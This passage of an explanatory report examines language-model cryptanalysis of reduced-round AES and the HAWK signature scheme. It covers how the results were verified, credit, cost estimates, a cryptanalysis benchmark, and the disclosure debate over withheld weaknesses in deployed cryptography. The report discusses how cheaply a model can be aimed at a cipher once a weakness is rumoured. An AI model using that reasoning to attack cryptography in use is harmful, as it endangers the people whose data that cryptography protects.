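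Two descriptions of the Lean proof overstate what it shows. In their paper's overview, Nasr and Carlini say the proof shows that the attack rejects invalid keys with high probability, but they don't mention the two limits. The blog walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* says the proof checks the core bridge identity, the algebra that makes the right guess match. The Lean theorem in the paper doesn't cover that algebra.

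### Running all the steps together

Nasr and Carlini ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher that has seven rounds, like the real target, but a block of only four six-bit cells and a 24-bit key. Trying every key would take far less work, since there are fewer than 17 million, while the attack's table required computing about 71 billion entries, which took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. They wanted to run every stage, from collecting messages to recovering the key, without giving the program any secret information.

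The attack recovered all eight random keys, taking between 45 seconds and two and a quarter minutes for each. Six of the 14 batches of messages it used didn't contain the kind of message pair it needs, and those six produced only false alarms, as they should have. Across all the batches, 4.60% of lookups gave a match, compared with a predicted 4.59%. Most of the false alarms came from the compressed way the program stored its table. In a separate run, the attack recovered all 50 keys.

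The 24-bit miniature is too small to test the first fingerprint, and success on it doesn't guarantee success on AES. So Nasr and Carlini also attacked real seven-round AES-128, with two shortcuts. The test program used the key to supply the one correct table entry, along with millions of decoys, and to pick out the rare message pair that a real attacker would have to find among 2^105 messages. After that, it used only information an attacker would have. For all 50 random keys tested, it distinguished the right guess from more than 16,000 wrong ones and then worked out the rest of the key.

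Skipping the search for the message pair adds little risk, because that step is unchanged from the 2013 attack. Supplying the table entry limits the test more. The test would still expose a failure to recognise the right guess, but its lack of false alarms in 1.66 million lookups is weak evidence, because a 13-byte fingerprint would almost never match by accident in such a small table.

The Hacker News (2026) reviewed the released code and found separate programs in C, Python and Rust for testing the components. Agreement between them makes a simple coding error less likely. But Nasr and Carlini designed the tests and had a language model carry them out, and they don't say which model. If the model got part of the attack wrong, it could repeat the mistake in all three languages. The complete key recoveries are less vulnerable to this kind of mistake, because a trial encryption shows whether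 a key is correct.

### Is the speedup real?

Matthew Green wrote on his blog the day after publication that nobody can run the attack, so the speedup is only theoretical and might not appear in practice once somebody worked out the details. His doubt is reasonable because the headline figures count table lookups, and some lookups take a computer much longer than others.

The paper already included a partial check. Nasr and Carlini wrote fast versions of both attacks and timed them on the same machine. Almost all the work is computing table entries and testing candidates for part of the key, each repeated an enormous number of times. The researchers measured how many processor cycles each step took and multiplied by the number of repetitions.

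| | New attack | 2013 attack, with the new programming techniques | 2013 attack, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table entry (measured) | 376 cycles | 287 cycles | 11,493 cycles |
| One candidate (measured) | 649 cycles | 117,141 cycles | 371,236 cycles |
| Whole attack (projected) | 2^98.0 cycles | 2^104.84 cycles | 2^106.5 cycles |

By these measurements, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, whereas counting lookups had given a factor of about 840. Part of the difference is due to the timed program leaving out one of the optimisations. The measured speedup is within the range of 200 to 800 times that Anthropic announced.

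Some of the model's optimisations would also speed up the 2013 attack. The middle column is a stricter test because it adds them to that attack, and the new attack is then only about 115 times faster. This is the better estimate of what the Möbius Bridge itself contributes.

The projection assumes 2^80 table entries for the 2013 attack, although the same paper gives 2^88 for the version that uses 2^105 plaintexts. Correcting this would make the published attack only about 3% slower.

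Nobody can measure how long lookups would take in a table this large. Including that time would probably favour the new attack, which makes 256 times fewer lookups.

The new attack and the 2013 attack can be compared directly on the miniature cipher. Once the tables were built, the new attack took an average of 38 seconds per key, and the 2013 attack with the same programming techniques took 680 seconds. But the new attack's table took 27 minutes to build and the older attack's took 14, so an attacker who wanted only one key would have finished slightly sooner with the older attack. On AES, building the table is projected to be a little over a third of the new attack's work, so the new attack would keep its advantage.

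The gain appears on a real processor, though it is smaller than the gain measured in lookups. This mostly answers Green's doubt as it applies to the attacker's computation.

The version that balances time, data and memory at about 2^96 each has been tested less. Nasr and Carlini checked its fingerprints on 300 million suitable message pairs, and it recognised 99.0% of them, as predicted. They calculated the work needed to build its 480 tables rather than measuring it. If its fingerprints are not assumed to match at the random rate, the attack's complexity rises from 2^96.3 to 2^96.9, which is still better than the 2013 attack.

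### A month of checking

Anthropic says two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the attack. They were not experts in cryptography, though according to the walkthrough, Nasr and Carlini have long records in security research. The work took several hundred hours, including time spent learning enough cryptography to follow the attack and preparing the paper.

Nasr and Carlini think they could have finished the paper about ten times faster if software could check such attacks automatically. They write that a process in which people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable".

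Neither author was a specialist, so outside review mattered more than usual. Nasr and Carlini thank six cryptographers for commenting on a draft, all of whom have published attacks on reduced-round AES. Derbez and Jean helped develop the 2013 attack. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir developed the 2010 attack it builds on, and the sixth reader was Eyal Ronen.

The six people who commented on a draft did not necessarily confirm the result. None of them is known to have publicly endorsed the attack, and it isn't clear how much the paper changed after they read it. Some of them may be among the unnamed academics Anthropic says it consulted.

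No correction or complete outside check of the AES paper is known. The closest thing to independent support is a paper by Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which the Cryptology ePrint Archive received the day after Anthropic published. They also improve the 2013 attack on seven rounds by exploiting the reciprocal inside the S-box, and report savings in time and memory. They use the cross-ratio to get past a single reciprocal that has secret key material on both sides. Claude Mythos Preview had tried to follow the cross-ratio through several rounds before giving up on it.

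Four academics are unlikely to have done all this work in a day, so they probably reached the idea independently. Their paper makes it more plausible that the S-box's structure can speed up this attack, but it contains no check of Anthropic's fingerprints or complexity estimates.

### Who will check the next result?

Anthropic expects cryptography to follow software security, where models already report bugs faster than people can check and fix them. The AES attack supports this prediction, but two non-specialists spent part of the month learning the field. Specialists such as Derbez or Jean might have needed much less time, though there are few of them and they have other work.

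Saarinen had asked for either a machine-checkable proof or a scaled-down demonstration. The AES paper includes both, yet its authors still needed a month to check the attack. The proof covers only one part of the attack, and the demonstration can't show what happens at full size. Saarinen's rule would filter out many bad claims with little effort, but an attack like this one would still need expert review.

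Saarinen also predicts that conferences that already ask for code will start asking for machine-checkable proofs when a proof is central to a paper. He points out that reviewers had trouble keeping up even without AI. Some conference papers now run to 80 pages, 50 of them proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. But some standard ways of proving a scheme secure are still hard to express in Lean, and attacks such as the AES one depend on estimates that no one knows how to prove.

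Even a complete formal proof establishes only the statement its author wrote down. Green made this point about Lean, and it applies to the AES theorem. Someone who read only the theorem's conclusion would expect almost no false alarms, but the attack would produce 2^76. An expert still has to judge whether a theorem covers what matters, although reading a statement is much quicker than checking a long proof.

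Trying to formalise a proof can also expose mistakes. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which could have threatened the lattice schemes NIST has standardised. When Saarinen looked into formalising it, he could formalise the algorithm but not the proof, because at least two steps in the proof looked wrong. By 15 August, three other researchers had shown that the algorithm cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

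*When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (Ivezic, 2026) describes another problem with using AI to check AI. Having two people check a result separately is valuable because they tend to overlook different things. If both relied on the same model, they may share its blind spots without knowing it.

Ivezic's example is a pair of papers on quantum encryption that appeared about three hours apart in July. The two groups worked separately and used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in very different ways, yet arrived at the same basic construction and proof strategy. Ivezic acknowledges that they agreed on a correct answer rather than making the same mistake, but the example is still a reason to ask which tools reviewers used. Saarinen has models from different companies check each other's work, which should help because their training differs.

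Apon wanted the field to agree on how to judge such claims. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the main conferences, already requires authors who use substantial AI-generated content to list the tools, versions and prompts. That rule covers formal submissions, but researchers often argue over a new attack in informal notes within days. Apon's own note on Simon's claim listed "Mr. Claude, Mrs. GPT" as co-authors, evidently as a joke, and did not say which versions he had used.

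Ivezic proposes that such notes end with two short sections, one on who found what and the other on who checked each claim, with which tools and how thoroughly. He takes the idea from Michael David Gardiner's note on Simon's claim, which describes its main result as "Checked carefully, but not adversarially and not by a second person." The AES paper already does much of this, since it separates proofs from measurements and assumptions. Under Ivezic's proposal, it would also have had to name the model that ran the tests and say what the six outside readers checked.

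## What the researchers contributed and what each discovery cost

The model produced most of the mathematics in both projects, and people did most of the supporting work. Outsiders can check this more easily for AES, because Anthropic published its researcher's main prompts for that project but none for HAWK. The account below of who did what is based on Anthropic's announcement and the two technical papers.

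| Task | HAWK | AES |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Presumably a person, but Anthropic doesn't say | A researcher, against the model's advice |
| Building the harness | Anthropic doesn't say who built it | A researcher built it and the model rewrote part of it |
| Proposing ideas | Mostly the model | The model |
| Running experiments | The model | The model |
| Deciding to continue | One agent carried on after another gave up; Anthropic mentions no human role | The researcher |
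| Verifying | The model wrote a test program; the authors and HAWK's designers checked the work | The authors designed the tests and a language model ran them |
| Writing up | The authors, with some help from AI | The authors, who don't mention whether AI helped |

### Choosing a problem and sticking to it

Frank Denis, a developer of cryptographic software, points out in *An improved attack on 7-round AES* that the model "didn't independently decide to study AES or publish a result". The prompts show that the researcher even had to overrule the model to keep it working on AES.

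The researcher had no evidence that a faster attack existed. Insisting on the target worked, but if the model had found nothing, the same insistence would look like mere stubbornness. Anthropic hasn't said how often its researchers pushed a model this hard on other problems and got nothing, so readers can't tell whether this success came from skill or luck.

The researcher's messages during those three days were so simple that a program could have sent most of them. Repeating one instruction every few hours, to stay on seven-round AES and look for something publishable, would have covered nearly all of them. That part of the job looks easy to automate, but deciding which problem is worth a week of work and $100,000 is harder.

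Anthropic says its researcher on HAWK advised the model, for example, on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking results by computer. Anthropic calls this direction "nontechnical". Most people would consider choosing a library a technical decision, although it requires no knowledge of lattices.

Such advice can matter a great deal because several agents working for days can easily repeat one another's failures if nobody keeps good records. The choice of software also affects what an attack can achieve. For the longest search in the HAWK-256 recovery, Straznickas and Weis used a program that other researchers had written to use a special feature of recent Intel processors. They don't say whether a person or the model chose it.

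### How autonomous was the model?

Nasr and Carlini make the strongest claim of autonomy, writing that a language model discovered their improvements "completely autonomously" and "fully end to end". Anthropic's announcement is slightly more qualified in places. It describes the model as working "almost entirely autonomously" on AES, "semi-autonomously" on HAWK, and "mostly autonomously" overall.

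For the AES mathematics, even the strongest wording holds up. Nasr and Carlini credit the model with the Möbius Bridge, the optimisations and the correctness arguments. So the proof that a right guess produces a match came from the model too, and the people whose names are on the paper checked it. During the three days after the switch to seven rounds, the model wrote roughly a hundred million tokens for each prompt it received. (Anthropic counts only the prompts it considers substantive, so there may have been others.)

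The phrase "end to end" fits the project as a whole less well, because a process that ran that way without people would also choose the problem and produce a result that others could rely on. Here, a person requested the work, it nearly stopped several times, and it took several hundred hours of human work to finish. The model had checked its own work, but not well enough for Nasr and Carlini to publish it.

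"Semi-autonomously" is a puzzling description of the HAWK work because it suggests that the model had more help than it did with AES, yet the help Anthropic describes sounds just as light. The HAWK researcher may have stepped in more often. Anthropic writes that one researcher "worked together with Claude" on HAWK for a week, while the AES agents ran for hours at a time between messages. Or the HAWK researcher may have given more technical advice than the two examples suggest. Weis's phrase on pqc-forum, "minimal technical guidance", is consistent with some advice. Until Anthropic publishes the messages, "semi-autonomously" is the safer description.

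An untrained person would not necessarily have got the same results. The HAWK researcher works in theoretical computer science, where arguments often turn one problem into another, as the HAWK attack does. Nasr and Carlini, who have had long careers in security research, knew how to design a test that a wrong attack would fail.

Denis concludes that a capable model can be useful to experienced people who pick its target, let it explore freely and verify the results that matter. Both projects fit that description, but there is no project run without experienced people to compare them with.

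### Who gets the credit

All four named authors are people. Denis defends that choice for AES, arguing that Nasr and Carlini are responsible for the work and that the model was a tool they used. He is right about responsibility, because people can hold the authors to account but not a model. If someone finds an error, the authors have to correct or withdraw the paper, and their reputations suffer.

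"Tool" is a less convincing description of where the ideas came from, since tools don't usually supply a paper's central idea. Nasr and Carlini address this by putting their own names on the title page and crediting Claude Mythos Preview in the acknowledgements with the technical results, so readers can tell who is responsible for the paper and where the attack came from.

The HAWK paper is vaguer. Straznickas and Weis write that "the majority of mathematical discoveries" in it were "AI-assisted", and that their own contribution was mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work". "AI-assisted" usually means that a person made the discovery with some help, but if they mainly directed, organised and verified, the model did more than assist. Leiden University was similarly modest about the model's role, reporting that Claude "helped discover" the attack.

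Straznickas and Weis also don't identify what falls outside the "majority". A person may have supplied the new proof that Ducas's method works on the uneven lattice, or only a minor lemma. They write that "we implemented the attack", using the customary "we" of scientific papers, while Anthropic's announcement credits the model with implementing a program to verify it. Both can be true if the researchers later reworked the model's program, but the paper alone doesn't show how much of the code a person wrote.

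The AES paper comes close to meeting the International Association for Cryptologic Research's rule on disclosing AI use, because it names the model and Anthropic published the main prompts. The HAWK paper's disclosure would fall short, since it names no model and gives no prompts. Neither paper had to comply when Anthropic released it, because the rule doesn't cover papers a company posts on its own website.

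Anthropic and the researchers both have some interest in how credit is described. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits when readers believe that a model made a discovery by itself. Researchers build careers on discoveries, so they normally benefit from claiming credit themselves. Here the researchers work for Anthropic, and their papers show both tendencies. The AES researchers claim less for themselves than the HAWK researchers do, although the model seems to have done most of the mathematics in both cases.

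Crediting earlier work is a separate problem. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for help with it, but they don't explain why AI-assisted work makes attribution harder. One likely reason is that an idea may come from a paper that no agent mentioned, and a researcher from another field may not recognise it. The language model was trained on a large amount of published work, and these agents could read more papers as they went. A specialist who has an idea, by contrast, can often remember which papers led to it.

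HAWK's designers were well placed to notice such gaps because two of them had written or co-written the main results the attack uses. The paper now compares the attack with five lines of earlier work in some detail. Relying on the designers was a sensible way to get the credit right, though it depended on the goodwill of people whose scheme the paper would undermine.

As a partial safeguard, the AES harness required an agent to name any published attack that performed as well as its own. This rule can stop an agent from falsely claiming a record, but it doesn't show where an idea came from, because a new, faster attack can still use the main idea of an older, slower one.

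### What "$100,000 in API cost" means

An API is the interface through which customers' programs send text to a model and get replies. Anthropic charges for this by the token, with a higher price for the output the model writes than for the input it reads. "API cost" therefore seems to mean what a customer would have paid for the same work. Anthropic itself probably spent less on chips and electricity.

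The HAWK attack cost $100,000, or about $1,700 an hour over 60 hours. Those hours could be the researcher's working time or the time the agents were running, but it isn't clear which.

An average of $1,700 an hour is a lot for one agent. Anthropic charged Project Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview. At that price, the hourly average would buy more than 13 million output tokens, or about 3,700 every second. A single copy of a large model normally writes far more slowly, so most of the money must have been spent on many agents working at once, on input, or on both.

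For AES, Anthropic also reports one billion output tokens. At a total of $100,000, that is $100 per million output tokens. This is an upper limit on the price Anthropic counted for output, because some of the money must have paid for input.

The published price was $125 per million output tokens, so a billion would have cost $125,000 before counting any input. The cost and the token count are therefore inconsistent at the published price.

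Rounding could explain some of the gap, since both figures are approximate. The billion tokens might also include early runs that Anthropic left out of the cost. Or Anthropic may have used a lower price. In June, before it published the attacks, Anthropic launched the successor model Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices the output would have cost $50,000, which leaves enough for five billion tokens of input. Anthropic hasn't said how it made the estimate.

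Discounts complicate things further. Anthropic's published rate card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, halves both prices for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests together and wait for the results. Agents that need each reply before taking the next step would have trouble using batch processing.

The discount for repeated input matters more to agents. An agent typically rereads its instructions, notes and earlier results at every step. Rereading 100,000 tokens costs $1 per step at the ordinary Mythos 5.1 input price, or two and a half cents if the system has stored the text from the previous step. Over a thousand steps, rereading costs either $1,000 or $25, plus a charge for storing new text, so two honest estimates for the same project could be very different.

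Whatever the right total was in July, the same number of tokens would cost less now. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, both 32% of the Claude Mythos Preview prices. A project that cost $100,000 at the old prices would cost about $32,000 at the new ones, though the newer model might need more or fewer tokens.

### What the figure leaves out

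The largest known omission from the figure is the several hundred hours that people spent on the AES attack. Assuming an hour of a researcher's time cost Anthropic $200, 300 hours would add $60,000. The true cost could easily be higher because AI companies compete for such researchers, and in that case the people would have cost about as much as the model.

Anthropic gives no comparable figure for HAWK. One researcher worked with the model for a week, and two wrote the paper. HAWK's designers also reviewed the attack, and Anthropic's costs don't include their time.

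Someone also had to spend time building the AES harness, and Anthropic doesn't say how much. Researchers can reuse a harness on other ciphers, so later results need little further work on it.

Checking the AES attack probably used tokens too, because a language model ran the experiments. Anthropic describes the $100,000 as the cost to "develop" each result, which may or may not include those experiments. For HAWK, Anthropic applies the figure to the discovery process, and the 60 hours include verification.

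Ordinary computing probably cost little by comparison. The AES agent in the released session could use 30 processor cores for 24 hours, or 720 core-hours. Cloud companies charge roughly five cents per core-hour, so the session's computing would cost about $36, and a hundred such sessions about $3,600. One HAWK-256 recovery takes about 355 core-hours, or roughly $18 at the same price. Experiments that need a lot of memory cost more, but only a great many of them would change the total much.

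Failed attempts could change the cost figure far more. It may not include the early AES runs, and the researchers may have tried other algorithms before HAWK and AES. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did, or how much they spent on any such attempts.

### How often an attempt succeeds

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing. At $100,000 each, that would pay for up to a thousand projects like these, but would yield fewer than a thousand discoveries if some projects failed.

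If one attempt in five succeeds, there are on average four failures for each discovery. If failed and successful attempts each cost $100,000, the total cost per discovery is $500,000. Failures may cost less, because a researcher can stop a hopeless search early, or more, because a search that finds nothing has no natural end. The AES researcher kept the model going after several points at which someone else might have stopped.

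| Attempts that succeed | Cost per discovery if a failure costs $100,000 | Cost per discovery if a failure costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $500,000 | $180,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $2,000,000 | $480,000 |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a success rate or the number of targets its researchers tried. Anthropic writes that it broadened its search after seeing these two results, so HAWK and AES may have been among its first serious attempts, which would suggest a high success rate. But it also calls these two attacks the strongest it had found so far, so readers are seeing the best of a larger group.

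Even success on both targets would be weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. A model that succeeds on only one target in four would still succeed on both of its first two about 6% of the time. The two targets also aren't typical of cryptography. Most of the pieces of the HAWK attack had already been published, and any improvement on a 13-year-old record for AES counted as a success, however impractical.

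Nobody adds up the years that cryptographers spent on failed attacks either, so there is no reliable price for a human discovery to compare with $100,000. This makes it hard to test claims that the model is cheaper than people, although a government, a large company or a well-funded university group could clearly afford $100,000.

A body like NIST most needs to know how often a model finds a flaw when there is one. Searching all eight remaining signature candidates would cost $800,000 at Anthropic's figure, which is not much for a standard that the world may use for decades. But most of those searches might find nothing, and NIST would have to decide how much that should increase its confidence in the candidates.

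Suppose NIST gives a candidate a 20% chance of having a flaw of this kind. If the model finds such flaws nine times in ten, an unsuccessful search should lower that estimate to about 2%. If it finds them only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%, and NIST would have spent $100,000 to learn almost nothing.

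## Later results on other ciphers and on cryptography in use

By the time Anthropic published the attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES in July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had also found attacks on shortened versions of two more ciphers and made smaller gains on three other algorithms. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing newer models, had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. They did not publish the methods or name the algorithms.

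### Five more algorithms

Anthropic described the other results in two paragraphs near the end of its July announcement. The most striking concerns LEA, the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm, a cipher for small, low-power devices that is part of an international standard. Serpent is an older cipher with unusually many rounds. Salsa20 encrypts data as a continuous stream. Poseidon and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint.

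| Target | Best published attack, according to Anthropic | The model's attack |
|---|---|---|
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work | Fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions | "Practical", with no figures |
| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | No figures | Less than ten times better |

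LEA encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so 2^30 plaintexts come to about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The earlier attack needed more data than anyone could ever collect. In that respect the LEA result goes further than the AES one, which reduced the resources needed for an attack that is still impossible to carry out.

However, neither LEA nor Serpent lost any rounds of its safety margin. Researchers had already published attacks on 13 rounds of LEA and six rounds of Serpent, and the model found much more efficient attacks on the same number of rounds. Full LEA has 11 more rounds than the version it attacked, and full Serpent has 26 more.

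Anthropic was most confident about LEA because, as with HAWK, it could run the whole attack on a random key. It had not yet worked out exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, or whether the method extends to 14 rounds. The harder keys may explain why Anthropic gives the running time as under an hour in one sentence and "just a few hours" in another.

Anthropic gave less evidence for the other results. It called the Serpent attack a practical recovery of the full key, which suggests that someone could run it, but gave no running time. The gains on the other three algorithms were less than tenfold, or at most 3.3 bits, and gains that small depend heavily on the counting method. For AES, the choice of method alone changed the speedup from 200 times to 800. In July Anthropic released papers and code only for HAWK and AES and said it hoped to publish details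 of the others later, so outsiders then had to rely on Anthropic's claims about them.

### A benchmark with fixed targets

Anthropic chose which attacks to announce, so its list of successes can't show how often a model succeeds. A benchmark gives a better idea because its targets are fixed in advance. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested five models on 191 tasks covering six families of algorithms, including block ciphers and hash functions. Most of the targets came from four NIST competitions.

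Anthropic built the benchmark with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. Nasr and Carlini, who wrote the AES paper, are among its authors. Three of the five models tested are Anthropic's: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. The others are GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Fluri and colleagues sort the targets into three tiers. The first contains schemes with a known practical break, meaning an attack that somebody could carry out, and the models broke between 65% and 86% of them. The second contains schemes with no known practical break. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, and between 24 and 61 scaled-down versions. The third is a challenge set of algorithms in production use.

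A high score in the first tier may partly reflect memory, because the models could have seen the published attacks during training. The second tier tests discovery better, but a scheme without a practical break may already have a theoretical one, so a model that breaks it hasn't necessarily found the scheme's first flaw. Breaking a scaled-down version may also be weak evidence about the full one, just as recovering HAWK-256 keys did not by itself show how hard HAWK-512 would be to break.

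These scores help estimate how much a failed search should reassure a standards body, which Anthropic's cost figures left open. Suppose again that NIST gives a candidate a 20% chance of having a serious flaw. If a model finds such flaws between 65% and 86% of the time, an unsuccessful search should lower that estimate to between 3% and 8%. But the first tier contains flaws that people had already found. Flaws that survived years of review, as HAWK's did, are probably harder for models to find too, so a failed search should probably lower the estimate by less.

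Every model, including GLM-5.2, broke at least 65% of the first tier and at least six full-strength schemes in the second. So in July, a model that anyone could download and run without the developer's safeguards was already finding practical attacks that nobody had published. No company or government can withdraw GLM-5.2, though it may not have been close to the best models.

The security company Aviatrix lists two of the new findings in its summary of the benchmark. One is an attack that recovers keys from SpoC, a scheme that encrypts data and detects tampering. The other is an error in the security proof of KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys. An error in a proof removes a guarantee but doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way to break the scheme. NIST had decided against both schemes years earlier, so neither finding affected a standard.

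Anthropic planned to keep using CryptanalysisBench to track new models. It also promised to hold an academic workshop "in the coming weeks" on the role of language models in security and cryptography research.

### Closer to deployed systems

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, an internal research version of Claude found the results, and AI models wrote proofs of 132 main theorems for the Lean proof checker. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for problems underlying two of NIST's new standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. The algorithm exploits the structure of the family of number systems that HAWK also used.

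The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. The number of steps grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n measures the size of the number system. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises that expression from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. These figures show only how fast the work grows and omit factors that make the real attack require an enormous amount of computation.

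Those factors determine whether the attack is a practical threat. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. The new algorithm also gains most as n grows, but both standards keep n fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more components.

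Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told people who already use the standards, "Right now, do nothing." He thought rushing to change keys or algorithms was riskier, because people make mistakes when they hurry. CIRG also recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, but expected researchers to improve the attack soon. It advised using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics.

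The result also bears on Matthew Green's optimism. In July he called it a perfect time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, "unless AIs succeed in undermining all of our hard problems altogether" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The lattice papers don't come close to that. Anthropic reported no better attacks that run on ordinary computers against mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attacks on lattices without the extra structure. Some of its other findings strengthened the case for those unstructured lattices.

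Anthropic handled these papers more openly than the HAWK attack. It sent them to several of the reviewers on 16 November, and CIRG published its assessment two weeks later, on the day the papers came out. CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems they had tried and failed to attack, and how much effort they had put into each. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a scheme has withstood a serious search or no model has examined it.

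### Weaknesses in cryptography people rely on

Two days later the US government issued a much more alarming notice. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for US intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices also said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

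Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). UK officials then confirmed that the discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

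The timing made it easy to confuse the undisclosed findings with the lattice papers. On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's recent results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to adopt them faster. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, pointed out that NIST's confidence seemed to concern only the published papers. Readers worried about the undisclosed findings learned almost nothing from NIST's statement.

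*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. After that week, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that each had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography on which internet security depends (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws have been there all along, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are unrelated to the lattice papers.

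The companies promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward the deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for critical systems.

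| | HAWK and AES, July | Lattice papers, November | Undisclosed findings, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they affect | A candidate and a shortened cipher | The mathematics behind new standards, but not at the sizes in use | Some cryptography in use |
| Who learned of them early | HAWK's designers, academics, and US government and industry partners | Several outside cryptographers | The US government and at least one other company, Cloudflare |
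| What became public | Papers and code | Papers and computer-checked proofs | The existence of the weaknesses and advice to migrate |
| Outside assessment | HAWK's designers confirmed that attack | Reviewers published their own analysis | UK officials confirmed a discovery, without details |

### Should the companies have published?

In July, Anthropic wanted academics to help decide how to handle weaknesses like these. By December, the companies and the US government had decided how to handle this case, with little visible involvement from academics.

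The case for withholding the methods is strong. HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme in a day because nobody depended on it. Replacing an algorithm that the internet uses takes years, and anyone who knew the method could try to develop it into a usable attack in the meantime. Adversaries are also already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warned. Switching to a new algorithm doesn't protect data that has already been recorded, so each year that a method stays secret gives that data more time to lose its value.

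Defenders also don't need to know the method to protect themselves, because replacements already exist. A bank can move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA without knowing what is wrong with the cryptography it used before. HAWK's designers, by contrast, had to study the attack to decide whether they could repair their scheme.

Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. A bank with thousands of systems has to decide which to replace first, and it can't do that well without knowing which are affected. Soghoian feared that people would rush the whole change, without the years of planning and testing that programmers had before 2000 to fix software that stored only two digits of the year. A hurried migration costs more and can take important systems offline. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes an "information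 vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire rumours, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

On the other hand, naming the algorithm would help attackers more than it would have before models could do this work. Claude Mythos Preview nearly stopped looking for attacks on AES on the grounds that there was nothing to find. Someone who knows that a particular algorithm has a weakness can tell a model to keep looking, and a search costs about $100,000 at the July price. This is a valid reason to withhold the name, though it weakens as outsiders narrow down the possibilities themselves.

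How long the secret can last depends on how soon someone else finds the same thing. That may not be long, since two companies found weaknesses separately, although it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones. With HAWK, two other groups soon found attacks too, but theirs were weaker than Anthropic's. An outsider may therefore need more time to match the best result than to find some flaw in the same algorithm.

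Secrecy also weakens trust. Anyone with a large enough server can check the HAWK attack, but the public has to rely on companies and governments for everything it knows about the December findings, including the claim that there is no immediate threat. Soghoian adds that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which it might have wanted to keep for its own spying. The companies also withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't judge how quickly anyone acted.

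The lattice papers suggest a compromise in which the companies could brief a group of outside cryptographers and let them publish their own judgement of how serious the problem is, without revealing the method. Similarly, Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. He wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. He says the people who now know the details have had to promise secrecy.

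A publication date would also help. Software researchers often set one so that a developer can't postpone a repair forever. The companies gave no date, and choosing one is hard because some organisations will still be using the old algorithms long after Anthropic and OpenAI have finished their own migrations. But a promise to review the decision every six months would at least keep the temporary secrecy from becoming permanent by default.

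### Who controls the research

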